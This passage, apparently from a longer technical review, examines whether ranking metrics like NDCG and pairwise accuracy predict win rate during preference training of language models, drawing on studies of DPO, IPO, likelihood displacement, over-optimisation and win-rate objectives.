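The most important omission is which score orders the responses. Raw log-likelihood, per-token log-likelihood and the log-ratio can give three different orders, as the first section showed, and Zhou and colleagues train with a fourth score:

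$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + m\,q(y) - b\,V_{q(y)}$$

The first term is the per-token log-likelihood. In the second, $q(y)$ is the response's rank, counting from 0 for the best, and $m$ is a positive constant. In the third, $V_{q(y)}$ is a running average of the per-token log-likelihoods of past responses at that rank, and $b$ controls its influence, with a default of 1. (The letters $m$ and $b$ replace the paper's own symbols, which already have other meanings here.)

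The second term raises the scores of lower-ranked responses relative to higher-ranked ones, so the policy has to prefer the better response by some margin before that response scores higher. This works as a margin only if $q$ is the rank given by the labels. Zhou and colleagues call $q$ only the ranking position, and later use the same symbol for the rank given by the model's own scores.

If $q$ does come from the labels, the score contains information about the right answer, so ordering responses by it doesn't measure the policy's preferences alone. Suppose the policy gives the best response on a list of eight a log-likelihood of −1.2 per token and the worst −1.6, while the running averages for those ranks are −1.3 and −1.7. The best response has the higher per-token likelihood. But with $b = 1$, both responses score 0.1 above their averages, and the worst gains a further $7m$, so it scores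 higher than the best for any positive $m$.

NDCG computed from this score could therefore be low for a policy that orders responses well by likelihood. It could also change between checkpoints partly because the running averages had moved. The score would be sensible to train on but odd as a measure of the policy's ordering. Per-token log-likelihood without the extra terms would be the natural choice for evaluation, and Zhou and colleagues may well have used it. Anyone repeating the study, or monitoring their own run in the same way, would need to know which score the study used.

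### Other evidence across checkpoints

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a second test. In the 2025 version of their paper, they track ranking during training by counting successful rank flips, which are pairs that the reference model orders wrongly and the policy orders correctly. They report that their NDCG-based method produces more of these flips than DPO does. They also report higher win rates on most of their benchmarks. They used several judges, partly to reduce the effect of overfitting to the reward model that labelled their data. These results fit the view that better ranking goes with better writing. But the main win-rate results compare finished models, so they don't show whether rank flips and win rate move together during training.

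A brief search found no other studies from 2025 or 2026 that measured a ranking metric against win rate across checkpoints. The direct evidence on NDCG therefore comes from two runs, which used small models from one family, one dataset and one loss.

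## The view that agreement lasts only while the model is close to its starting point

Chen and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion than Zhou and colleagues. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together until the model's weights had moved some distance from the reference model's. After that, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Much of their paper is about a more basic problem, which is that preference training barely changes how a model orders responses by likelihood.

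### Accuracy before and after preference training

Chen and colleagues tested public models on six preference datasets. On most datasets with pairs, the preference-trained models ordered at best about 60% of pairs correctly. They were hardly better than the models they were trained from. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's dialogues, the per-token accuracy of Llama 2 7B was 52.1% before preference training and 52.0% after. Tulu 2 went from 51.8% to 51.4%, and Zephyr from 49.5% to 50.9%. With samples of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so none of these changes is distinguishable from noise.

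The exception was a dataset of machine-written answers, on which three of the four preference-trained models reached 94 to 95% accuracy by the per-token score. Their predecessors had already scored about 94%, so preference training doesn't explain the high accuracy.

The training data for many public models is undocumented, so some may have scored low because the preferences they learned differed from those in the test. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated how accurate a perfectly trained model would be, and trained their own models.

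### What perfect training would achieve

The ideal accuracy follows from the formula for the best possible policy in the first section. Dividing that policy's probability for the preferred response by its probability for the rejected one cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves the reference model's ratio times $e^{(r_w-r_l)/\beta}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, then $e^{r_w-r_l}$ equals the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Taking logarithms gives

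$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - c, \qquad c = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

The constant $c$ is positive when the reference model gives the worse response a higher probability. The ideal policy corrects that mistake only if the log-odds of the raters' preference, divided by $\beta$, exceed $c$. If three of four raters prefer $y_w$, the ideal policy corrects mistakes with $c$ below about 11 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only those with $c$ below about 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1. Perfect training can therefore leave some pairs in the wrong order, because the objective also rewards staying near the reference model.

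This calculation needs individual votes, which few datasets include. Chen and colleagues used a set with four raters per pair, and treated a unanimous vote as odds of about a thousand to one. They didn't know what $\beta$ the public models' developers had used, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median. This ideal accuracy ranged from 73% to 99%, depending on the model and the score. Actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower.

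The exact size of these gaps is doubtful. Ideal accuracy falls as $\beta$ rises, so the median is the result for $\beta = 1$, which may be far from what the developers used. The figures for raw likelihood also look too high. At $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote shifts the log-ratio by only 0.7, yet the ideal accuracy for Zephyr is 90%, compared with 42% for its reference model. That would require about half of all pairs to have a $c$ between 0 and 0.7, but the log-likelihoods of whole responses usually differ by much more. It still seems likely that perfect training would correct many more pairs than real training does, because at $\beta = 0.1$ a unanimous vote can outweigh a $c$ of up to 69.

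### How low the loss must go

The next result, their Theorem 4.1, helps to explain why real training falls short. Let $u$ be the policy's log-likelihood for the preferred response minus its log-likelihood for the rejected one. The DPO loss on the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(u + c)\big)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when $u$ is at least zero. The loss falls as $u$ rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when

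$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. The table gives the level it must reach when $\beta = 0.1$. It also gives the slope of the loss at that level, which determines how strongly training still pushes the two responses apart.

| Reference model's mistake, $c$ | Loss needed to correct it | Slope, relative to the start of training |
|---|---|---|
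| 10 | 0.31 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.009% |

The loss on a pair with $c = 50$ has to fall almost to zero before the pair's ranking changes, and by then the pair has almost no influence on the training updates. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, any loss below 0.6 guarantees that the ranking is still correct.

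A large $c$ often reflects response length more than quality. In one of the paper's hard examples, the user thanks the assistant for advice about choosing a VPN service. The preferred response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's $c$ is 458, because a long paragraph has a far lower probability than two or three words. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the policy gave the paragraph a higher likelihood. Failing to do so is weak evidence about whether the model can recognise good advice. The theorem applies to raw likelihood, and there is no equivalent threshold for the per-token score.

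To see how many rankings change in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues, using three random seeds for each, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order were in the right order when validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mostly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise.

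This makes raw ranking accuracy a rather insensitive way to monitor DPO. If about 54% of pairs start in the wrong order, as they did for Pythia on this dataset, correcting a tenth of them raises accuracy by about five points at most, and all the useful training has to show up within that range.

### Win rate rises, then falls

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate in two experiments. In one, they measured both at checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during a single epoch of DPO. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 compared 500 of the policy's responses with the reference model's. Accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while win rate declined.

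In the other experiment, they multiplied $c$ in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$ and trained nine models, with $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 (standard DPO has $\gamma = 1$). The loss needed to correct a pair becomes $-\log\sigma(\gamma\beta c)$, so with $\gamma = 0$ it is 0.69 for every pair, however badly the reference model ranks that pair. Larger values of $\gamma$ make mistakes harder to correct and keep the weights closer to where they started. Accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more. Among models further from the reference model, higher accuracy went with lower win rate.

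The loss on test data was still falling when win rate began to decline, so this doesn't look like ordinary overfitting. A developer who tracked only test loss and ranking accuracy would have seen both improve, and would have kept training the model while its win rate fell.

Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the gap between responses too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. Neither experiment tests this explanation. They also suggest that developers could use the point where accuracy and win rate diverge to decide when to collect preferences on new responses from the current policy.

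The evidence for the pattern itself is limited. Both experiments used one model size and one dataset, and the paper plots the relationship without giving correlation coefficients. With only 500 responses per checkpoint, small changes in win rate between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. But the pattern is more credible because it appears both over training time and across values of $\gamma$.

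Chen and colleagues measured closeness as the distance between the models' weights, which is only loosely related to how much their outputs differ. *AMaPO* (2025) cites them for the claim that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence, a measure of that difference in outputs, but Chen and colleagues' experiments don't establish such a range. Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct replication on newer models, so the best additional evidence comes from two other studies from 2024.

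### Good classifiers that write worse responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated why training on fixed preference pairs gives worse results than training on pairs the policy has just generated. One hypothesis was that policies trained on fixed pairs (offline policies) were poor at telling better responses from worse ones.

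The models had 770 million parameters and were trained on four datasets of summaries and dialogue. A much larger model labelled the pairs of responses and also judged win rates on 2,048 prompts. Both kinds of training used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, and they differed only in where the pairs came from.

The results contradicted the hypothesis. Offline policies classified 60 to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly. Online policies, which are trained on their own responses, classified slightly under 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Even among the offline results, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate.

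The comparison shows that a policy can write well without ranking a fixed list well, and that using the same model to label pairs and judge win rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation. As Tang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that classifying well makes a model write badly. Online training doesn't optimize accuracy on a fixed dataset. Its pairs change as the policy changes, so the policy can move towards better responses without learning to order the old ones.

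Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar with GPT-4 as the judge. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC. Accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no discernible relationship. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate.

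Both studies scored responses by the log-ratio and so measured reward accuracy, whereas Chen and colleagues used raw likelihood. DPO-type training can raise reward accuracy substantially while barely changing raw ranking accuracy, so a weak correlation between reward accuracy and win rate doesn't show that raw ranking accuracy would also correlate weakly with win rate. *AMaPO* treats the two accuracies as equivalent for most methods like DPO, but they are equivalent only when the reference model gives both responses the same likelihood, or when the difference is too small to change their order.

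Reward accuracy may also depend on cues unrelated to quality. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that language models used as implicit reward models often generalise worse than separate reward models, and attributes this to reliance on superficial features of the tokens. A checkpoint's reward accuracy could therefore rise because it has learned the wording of good responses in the dataset, even if the responses it writes are no better.

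*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), by contrast, finds that models perform better when their implicit reward agrees more closely with the reward on the downstream task. The weak correlations above could be consistent with this if those preference pairs were a poor guide to what the judge rewards. Still, the finding is evidence against a general claim that a model's scores are unrelated to its performance.

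### Where the probability goes

Ranking a few responses correctly may not improve a model's writing. If the log-likelihood of every response on a list falls by the same amount, their order stays the same, whether they are ranked by raw likelihood or by log-ratio. But their total probability falls, and the lost probability must go to responses that aren't on the list. Ranking metrics computed from those scores can't measure where it went. Zhang and Ranganath similarly object that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce either response.

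DPO can lower the likelihood of preferred responses because its loss depends only on how much the preferred response's log-likelihood changes relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred response's log-likelihood falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 20, the loss improves as much as if the first had risen by 10 and the second had stayed the same.

Such falls are common. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell during every kind of training, most sharply with offline data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both preferred and rejected responses become much less likely after DPO, on test data as well as training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual preferred responses over four epochs of DPO, and 99.63% of those that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely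 in each of the next three.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can be harmful. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked for a one-word answer on whether it agrees with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". If the loss has fallen, "No" still ranks above "Never", so ranking accuracy and NDCG are perfect. Win rate would fall sharply, because the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

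The same effect can occur with longer responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their analysis traces displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, because an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses from the training data largely prevented the drop in refusals. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar effect. A DPO update on a single example raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended, but related responses interfered with each other in training on larger datasets.

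A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses isn't necessarily a bad sign. Developers often train the reference model on these responses, so their likelihood starts unusually high and almost any change to the policy will lower it. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rate at first rose as this likelihood fell, and declined only after the likelihood had fallen further. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, likewise report that a slightly lower likelihood tends to make outputs more diverse and helps the model generalise. Win rate depends on whether the responses that gain probability are as good as the ones that lose it.

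### How far is too far

Win rate tends to rise and then fall as a policy moves away from the reference model, whether or not anyone is tracking a ranking metric. Researchers call the decline over-optimisation, and usually measure the distance by KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

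The KL divergence from the starting model is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero at the start of training. Estimating it requires new responses but no judge, so it takes less work than measuring win rate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimisation sets in when a policy trains against a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the curve from that work also fits the win rates of DPO-type methods. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, it is

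$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The curve rises to a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact formula isn't important. If a ranking metric rises steadily with $d$, it correlates positively with win rate before the peak and negatively after it, which would produce the pattern that Chen and colleagues saw.

In Rafailov and colleagues' runs with weak constraints on KL divergence, win rate peaked after only a quarter of one epoch and then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to the problem. IPO kept models closer to the reference model than DPO did and led to less over-optimisation. Penalising length, an obvious feature to exploit, didn't prevent the decline.

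Tang and colleagues saw win rate rise and then fall as KL divergence grew in both online and offline training, so generating new responses during training doesn't remove the problem. Online policies did reach a higher peak. Offline training worked better when the policy's starting model had written at least one response in each pair. Using only responses from a strong online policy gave poor results, even though those responses were better. Offline training seems to depend more on how closely the responses resemble what the policy would write than on how good they are.

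A developer can look for some warning signs without a judge. Shi and colleagues identify two in the probabilities the policy gives to its most likely next tokens. One is a fall in their entropy, which means the policy is concentrating on fewer of them. The other is a fall in their total probability, which means the policy is giving more probability to unlikely tokens. Both use the policy's own probabilities, so they could show changes that don't appear in the ranking of a fixed list.

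### Whether this contradicts the NDCG results

Zhou and colleagues' high correlations between NDCG and win rate seem to conflict with these findings, but the studies differ in several ways.

| Study | Training | Score used to rank responses | Judge | Relation to win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Loss based on NDCG | Not specified | Reward model | Strong positive correlation |
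| Chen and colleagues | DPO and variants | Raw likelihood | GPT-4 | Positive, then negative |
| Tang and colleagues | Online and offline IPO | Log-ratio | Large preference model | Little correlation |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | DPO, IPO and SLiC | Log-ratio | GPT-4 | Little or none within a model size |

Zhou and colleagues' models may have stayed in the early phase, in which ranking and win rate improve together. The length of training can't show whether they did, because Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained for one epoch on Anthropic's dialogues. How far a model moves from its starting point in an epoch depends on the learning rate and the loss, and Zhou and colleagues report neither weight distance nor KL divergence for their checkpoints. Their training score has no term for the reference model, so it resembles the $\gamma = 0$ loss more than it resembles standard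 DPO. That would tend to let the policy move further, although a low learning rate could still keep it close.

The correlations that Zhou and colleagues report also don't rule out a decline in win rate near the end of training. Suppose NDCG rose by the same amount at each of eight checkpoints, while win rate rose by five points at each step up to the sixth checkpoint and then fell by four points at each of the last two. The correlation would still be 0.85, close to the 0.844 reported for the larger model. The smaller model's correlation of 0.952 allows less of a decline, but win rate could still have fallen slightly at the last checkpoint. A plot of both metrics over time would show much more clearly whether win rate declined.

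The choice of score could also account for some of the disagreement. If Zhou and colleagues computed NDCG from per-token likelihood, which their loss also uses, training could have changed that ranking directly, whereas DPO leaves most raw-likelihood rankings unchanged. Length also affects per-token and raw likelihood differently. If a policy learns to write longer, more detailed responses that its judge prefers, the per-token ranking can improve along with win rate while the raw ranking still places short replies like "You're welcome" above longer ones.

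## The view that win rate should be measured and optimised directly

The studies in the last two sections measure the relation between ranking and win rate. Zhang and Ranganath instead start from theory. They ask what an evaluation of a preference-trained model should depend on, and conclude that the evaluation has to be some form of win rate. If they are right, a ranking metric is useful only as far as it predicts win rate.

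### Why some form of win rate

To collect preference data, someone samples a prompt, samples two responses to it, and records which one a rater prefers. The data therefore reflect both preferences (how often one response beats another) and prevalences (how often each response comes up).

The general form of win rate compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with an opponent $\pi'$, which may be the reference model, the dataset or another policy:

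$$W_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi'}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is ordinary win rate.

For a finite set of responses, the argument that an evaluation must take this form is roughly as follows. To respect prevalences, a response that the policy or the opponent writes twice as often must count twice as much. The evaluation is then a sum over pairs of responses, with each pair's value $v(y,y')$ weighted by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\pi'(y'\mid x)$. To respect preferences, $v$ must be an increasing function of $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ alone, which is how often raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. This gives the formula above.

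NDCG and ranking accuracy fail the prevalence requirement because they give a list or pair the same weight however unlikely the policy is to write any of its responses. But the conclusion holds only if one accepts the requirements. A developer who worries about one disastrous response in ten thousand may want it to count for more than its prevalence, and one who values variety needs a measure that can't be written as a sum over separate responses. The theorem also concerns only what an evaluation should measure, so a metric that fails the requirements could still be a good predictor of one that meets them.

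### Which form, and against whom

The theorem does not specify $h$ or the opponent, and both choices can change which policy looks better. Suppose one policy beats the opponent 70% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 35% on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate, 70% against 67%. If $h$ is the log-odds, the second scores higher, 1.99 against 0.85, because log-odds rise steeply as the chance of winning approaches 100%.

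The opponent matters most when preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A policy that always writes A then does well against one that always writes B and badly against one that always writes C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that real preference data often contain such cycles, so there may be no response that beats all the others, and "the optimal policy" has no clear meaning. Win rate against a stated opponent is still well defined.

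Ordinary win rate also doesn't measure how much better a response is. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that when rewards are random, the policy with the best win rate can have a lower average reward than another policy. For example, if one action always earns 5 and another earns 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the second wins 60% of comparisons but averages only 3.6. Someone who cares about the size of failures would have reason to choose the first.

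### Two tests for a training method

Zhang and Ranganath divide training methods into those that optimise some form of win rate and those that don't. They credit the first group with two advantages, which can also be used to test a method. A method has win-rate correspondence if any improvement in its objective is an improvement in the win rate it targets, minus any penalty for moving away from the reference model. It has win-rate consistency if the best possible value of its objective gives the best possible value of that win rate.

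Reinforcement learning from human feedback passes both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$, so when $h$ is the log-odds, the win rate is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's. The opponent is fixed, so raising the policy's average reward raises this win rate by the same amount. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well against an opponent that is itself learning, passes with ordinary preference probabilities. Passing doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the trained policy's responses more often, because in practice the judge inside the objective is a learned model. If that model is wrong about the policy's new responses, training can raise the win rate computed from the model while the win rate based on human judgements falls.

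Zhang and Ranganath prove that DPO lacks these guarantees, as does supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which trains the model to imitate them. DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and unlimited data covers every response. Its main weakness is how it behaves before reaching that optimum, and all real training stops before then. As likelihood displacement shows, the loss can fall during this stage while the policy moves towards bad text.

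Correspondence with ordinary win rate can fail even when the pairs cover everything the policy could write. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model writes each half the time, and raters prefer the first 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, an untrained policy has a DPO loss of 0.69 on pairs of the two and a win rate of 50% against the reference model. A policy that writes the better response 99% of the time has a loss of 1.85 and a win rate of 55%. The loss is higher because the policy's implicit reward is far too confident about a 60% preference, but for winning comparisons that confidence does no harm. (A penalty for leaving the reference model would count against the second policy too, so the example concerns win rate without one.)

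Supervised fine-tuning has a more basic limit. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, a model that perfectly imitates the preferred ones will write responses as good as the better of two reference responses. The better of two beats a third two times in three, so win rate against the reference model can't exceed 67%, even if raters never disagree. When raters disagree more, the limit is much lower. If half the reference model's responses are of a better kind that raters prefer 70% of the time, imitation raises the share of that kind from 50% to 60% and win rate from 50% to 52%. A model that wrote only the better kind would have a win rate of 60%.

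### Two policies that separate ranking from win rate

The same reasoning applies to ranking metrics, as two constructed policies illustrate. Both give the eight responses on the card-trick list a total probability of 1%, but they order the list differently and write different responses the other 99% of the time.

The first policy ranks the eight responses on the list perfectly, with probabilities falling from 0.22% for the best to 0.03% for the worst. It puts the rest of its probability on text that beats the comparison response only 5% of the time. The second policy has the same eight probabilities in reverse, so the worst response is the most likely of the eight. It puts the rest of its probability on a response that is not on the list and wins 95% of the time.

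| | Perfect order, poor text | Reverse order, excellent text |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 1.00 | 0.70 (the minimum for this list) |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Win rate | at most 6% | at least 94% |

The limits on win rate hold however the judge rates the listed responses, because the policies generate them so rarely. If the eight responses are equally long and equally likely under the reference model, the metrics have the same values under all three scores from the first section. A good ranking is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a high win rate.

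Both policies have counterparts in real training. Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and it came to answer "Yes", much like the first policy. Tang and colleagues' online policies wrote well but ordered fixed pairs poorly, so they resemble the second in a milder form.

### What would restore the link

If the policy gives the list a total probability of $m$, then

$$\text{win rate} = m\,W_{\text{on}} + (1-m)\,W_{\text{off}}$$

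where $W_{\text{on}}$ and $W_{\text{off}}$ are its win rates when it writes a listed response and when it writes anything else. Ranking the list better can change only the first term directly. One could restore the link by assuming that $m$ is close to 1, but for responses of ordinary length it is practically zero. Even if $m$ were 1, the order alone wouldn't determine win rate, since a policy could rank the list perfectly and still give all eight responses nearly equal probability.

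A more realistic assumption concerns the responses the reference model might have written. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to a fresh response from the reference model, with ties counted as half a win. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, $w$ is one half. The ratio $\rho(y)$ of policy to reference probability averages 1 over the same responses, so for any prompt

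$$\text{win rate against the reference} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(y)\,w(y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\rho(y),\,w(y)\big)$$

Win rate exceeds 50% exactly when training has, on balance, raised the probability of the better responses among those the reference model would write. Defenders of ranking metrics need to assume that the policy's ordering of the list by log-ratio is representative of how training changed the probabilities of all these responses. This is more plausible if the list is a sample from the reference model, but Zhou and colleagues' lists were not.

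In the formula, win rate also depends on how much training changes the probabilities of responses, which ranking metrics don't measure. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are of a better kind that always beats the rest, so that $w$ is 0.75 for those and 0.25 for the others. If training multiplies their probabilities by 1.1 and 0.9, win rate is 52.5%. If it multiplies them by 1.9 and 0.1, win rate is 72.5%. The log-ratio ranks the two kinds perfectly in both cases, so a ranking metric would not change as win rate rose from 52.5% to 72.5%, which is most of the improvement. The metric tracks win rate only if the probability changes grow along with the share of responses that the policy orders correctly.

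While the policy is close to its starting point, one can skip the ranking and estimate win rate from the formula, weighting each stored response from the reference model by $\rho$. At a KL divergence of 10, however, most of the weight falls on responses that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 samples, and a stored set would probably contain none of them.

Related work relies on similar conditions. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) concerns policies that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The win rate of these policies can be recovered from logged preference pairs without the Bradley-Terry model if the data determine the preference probabilities for the responses the policy would give. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds win rate against any opponent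 that is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model to give any particular response.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a similar result for training. Methods like DPO that learn from fixed pairs reach the best policy only if the data satisfy a global coverage condition, while a weaker, partial condition is enough for online reinforcement learning. The first constructed policy shows what can go wrong without coverage, since the poor text it writes appears in none of the comparisons in the data.

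### The cost of optimising win rate directly

Zhang and Ranganath concede that methods that target win rate often do worse in practice despite their better theory, which they attribute to difficulties in optimisation. In their experiments, how well a run optimised its objective predicted performance better than choices that change the ideal solution, such as $h$ and $\beta$. A developer might therefore gain more from improving optimisation than from choosing an objective with better guarantees. They recommend either bringing methods like DPO closer to win-rate objectives or finding better ways to optimise those objectives.

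In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the update makes each response more or less likely depending on how it compares with the others. On average, this update follows the gradient of win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. The paper proves that, with fixed rewards and averaged updates, a policy can't settle permanently on inferior responses, because shifting even a little probability to a better response makes that response's probability grow.

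Real training uses samples instead of averages, though. If the better response has a probability of 0.1% and the policy generates eight responses per prompt, the better one appears in fewer than 1% of the groups of eight, and the other groups contain no direct evidence of it. DPO can raise the probability of a good response in its dataset however rarely the policy would generate it. This makes DPO easier to optimise, even though its loss is a less reliable guide to win rate.

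*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) may make the target easier to compute. The judge is a reward model, and a response's reward is replaced by $F(y)$, the share of the reference model's responses that it beats. The paper derives the optimal policy for an objective based on the best of $k$ responses. In the ordinary case of $k = 1$, and as long as ties are negligible, it simplifies to

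$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;C\,e^{F(y)/\beta}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

This resembles the formula behind DPO, but the normalising constant is the same for every prompt, so there is no need to estimate $Z(x)$. A developer can estimate $F$ from a stored set of reference-model responses that have been scored once. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy beats the reference model 90% of the time according to the reward model's scores. The formula doesn't guarantee that training will reach that policy.

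### The reply open to defenders of ranking metrics

The same formula partly supports the use of ranking metrics. At this optimum the log-ratio is $F(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, so the policy ranks every list perfectly by log-ratio if the labels come from the same reward model. A policy can have a high win rate without ranking well, as the second constructed policy does, but such a policy can't be the best one under this objective. The argument favours the log-ratio over the two likelihood scores, which also depend on how likely each response was before training.

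Defenders of ranking metrics can also reply that the constructed policies may never occur in ordinary training. Training starts from a model that already writes fluent text and changes it in small steps, and an update that makes one helpful answer more likely tends to do the same for similar answers outside the ranked lists. If so, ranking and win rate could move together through most of a run, even though their definitions don't require it.

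Whether they do is an empirical question. They diverged in Chen and colleagues' DPO runs, so ordinary training can separate them even with far less extreme policies. A developer could test the assumption by having a judge score a few hundred reference-model responses and computing the covariance between $\rho$ and $w$ on them at early checkpoints, while the weights are still moderate. If NDCG on the usual lists rises but this covariance doesn't, the lists are a poor guide to what the policy is learning to write.

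How useful ranking metrics are also depends on the training method. Online reinforcement learning generates new responses and scores them with a reward model at every step. Comparing those scores with stored scores for the reference model's responses to the same prompts gives a reward-model win rate with almost no extra computation, so using NDCG instead saves little. DPO on a fixed dataset produces no new responses during training, so the developer has to generate them just to measure win rate.

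## The view that ranking errors differ in how much they harm the trained model

In the studies so far, the policy itself ranks the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model that guides training also ranks responses, and researchers usually judge it by its accuracy on labelled pairs.

Evidence on whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy tests the assumption behind plain ranking accuracy that all errors matter equally. It can't settle whether NDCG tracks win rate during a run, because a reward model's accuracy is fixed before the policy's training begins, while the policy's own ranking accuracy changes from checkpoint to checkpoint.

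### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) compared nine reward models by using each to build preference pairs, then training a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs with DPO. To build the pairs, the original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses, and collected 12,190 votes.

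The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, with 95% confidence intervals of about ten points either way. A gap of 44 points means the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced policies no better than the starting point.

Frick and colleagues then checked which of 12 metrics, measured across 12 domains, best predicted these scores. Seven of the metrics compare the reward model with about 16,000 human votes. The other five test whether it prefers correct answers to incorrect ones on problems with checkable solutions. Plain accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. Accuracy on the checkable problems was also predictive, especially in mathematics. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.60 for average accuracy on these problems and 0.75 for mathematics alone.

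The rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, had almost no relation to the outcome. Frick and colleagues used them to compare orderings of 20 language models, after averaging over all of each model's responses. Kendall's tau over a list of individual responses would instead be pairwise accuracy on another scale. A reward model could order the 20 models correctly by recognising the general style of strong models, but training depends on its judgements of individual responses, which could still often be wrong.

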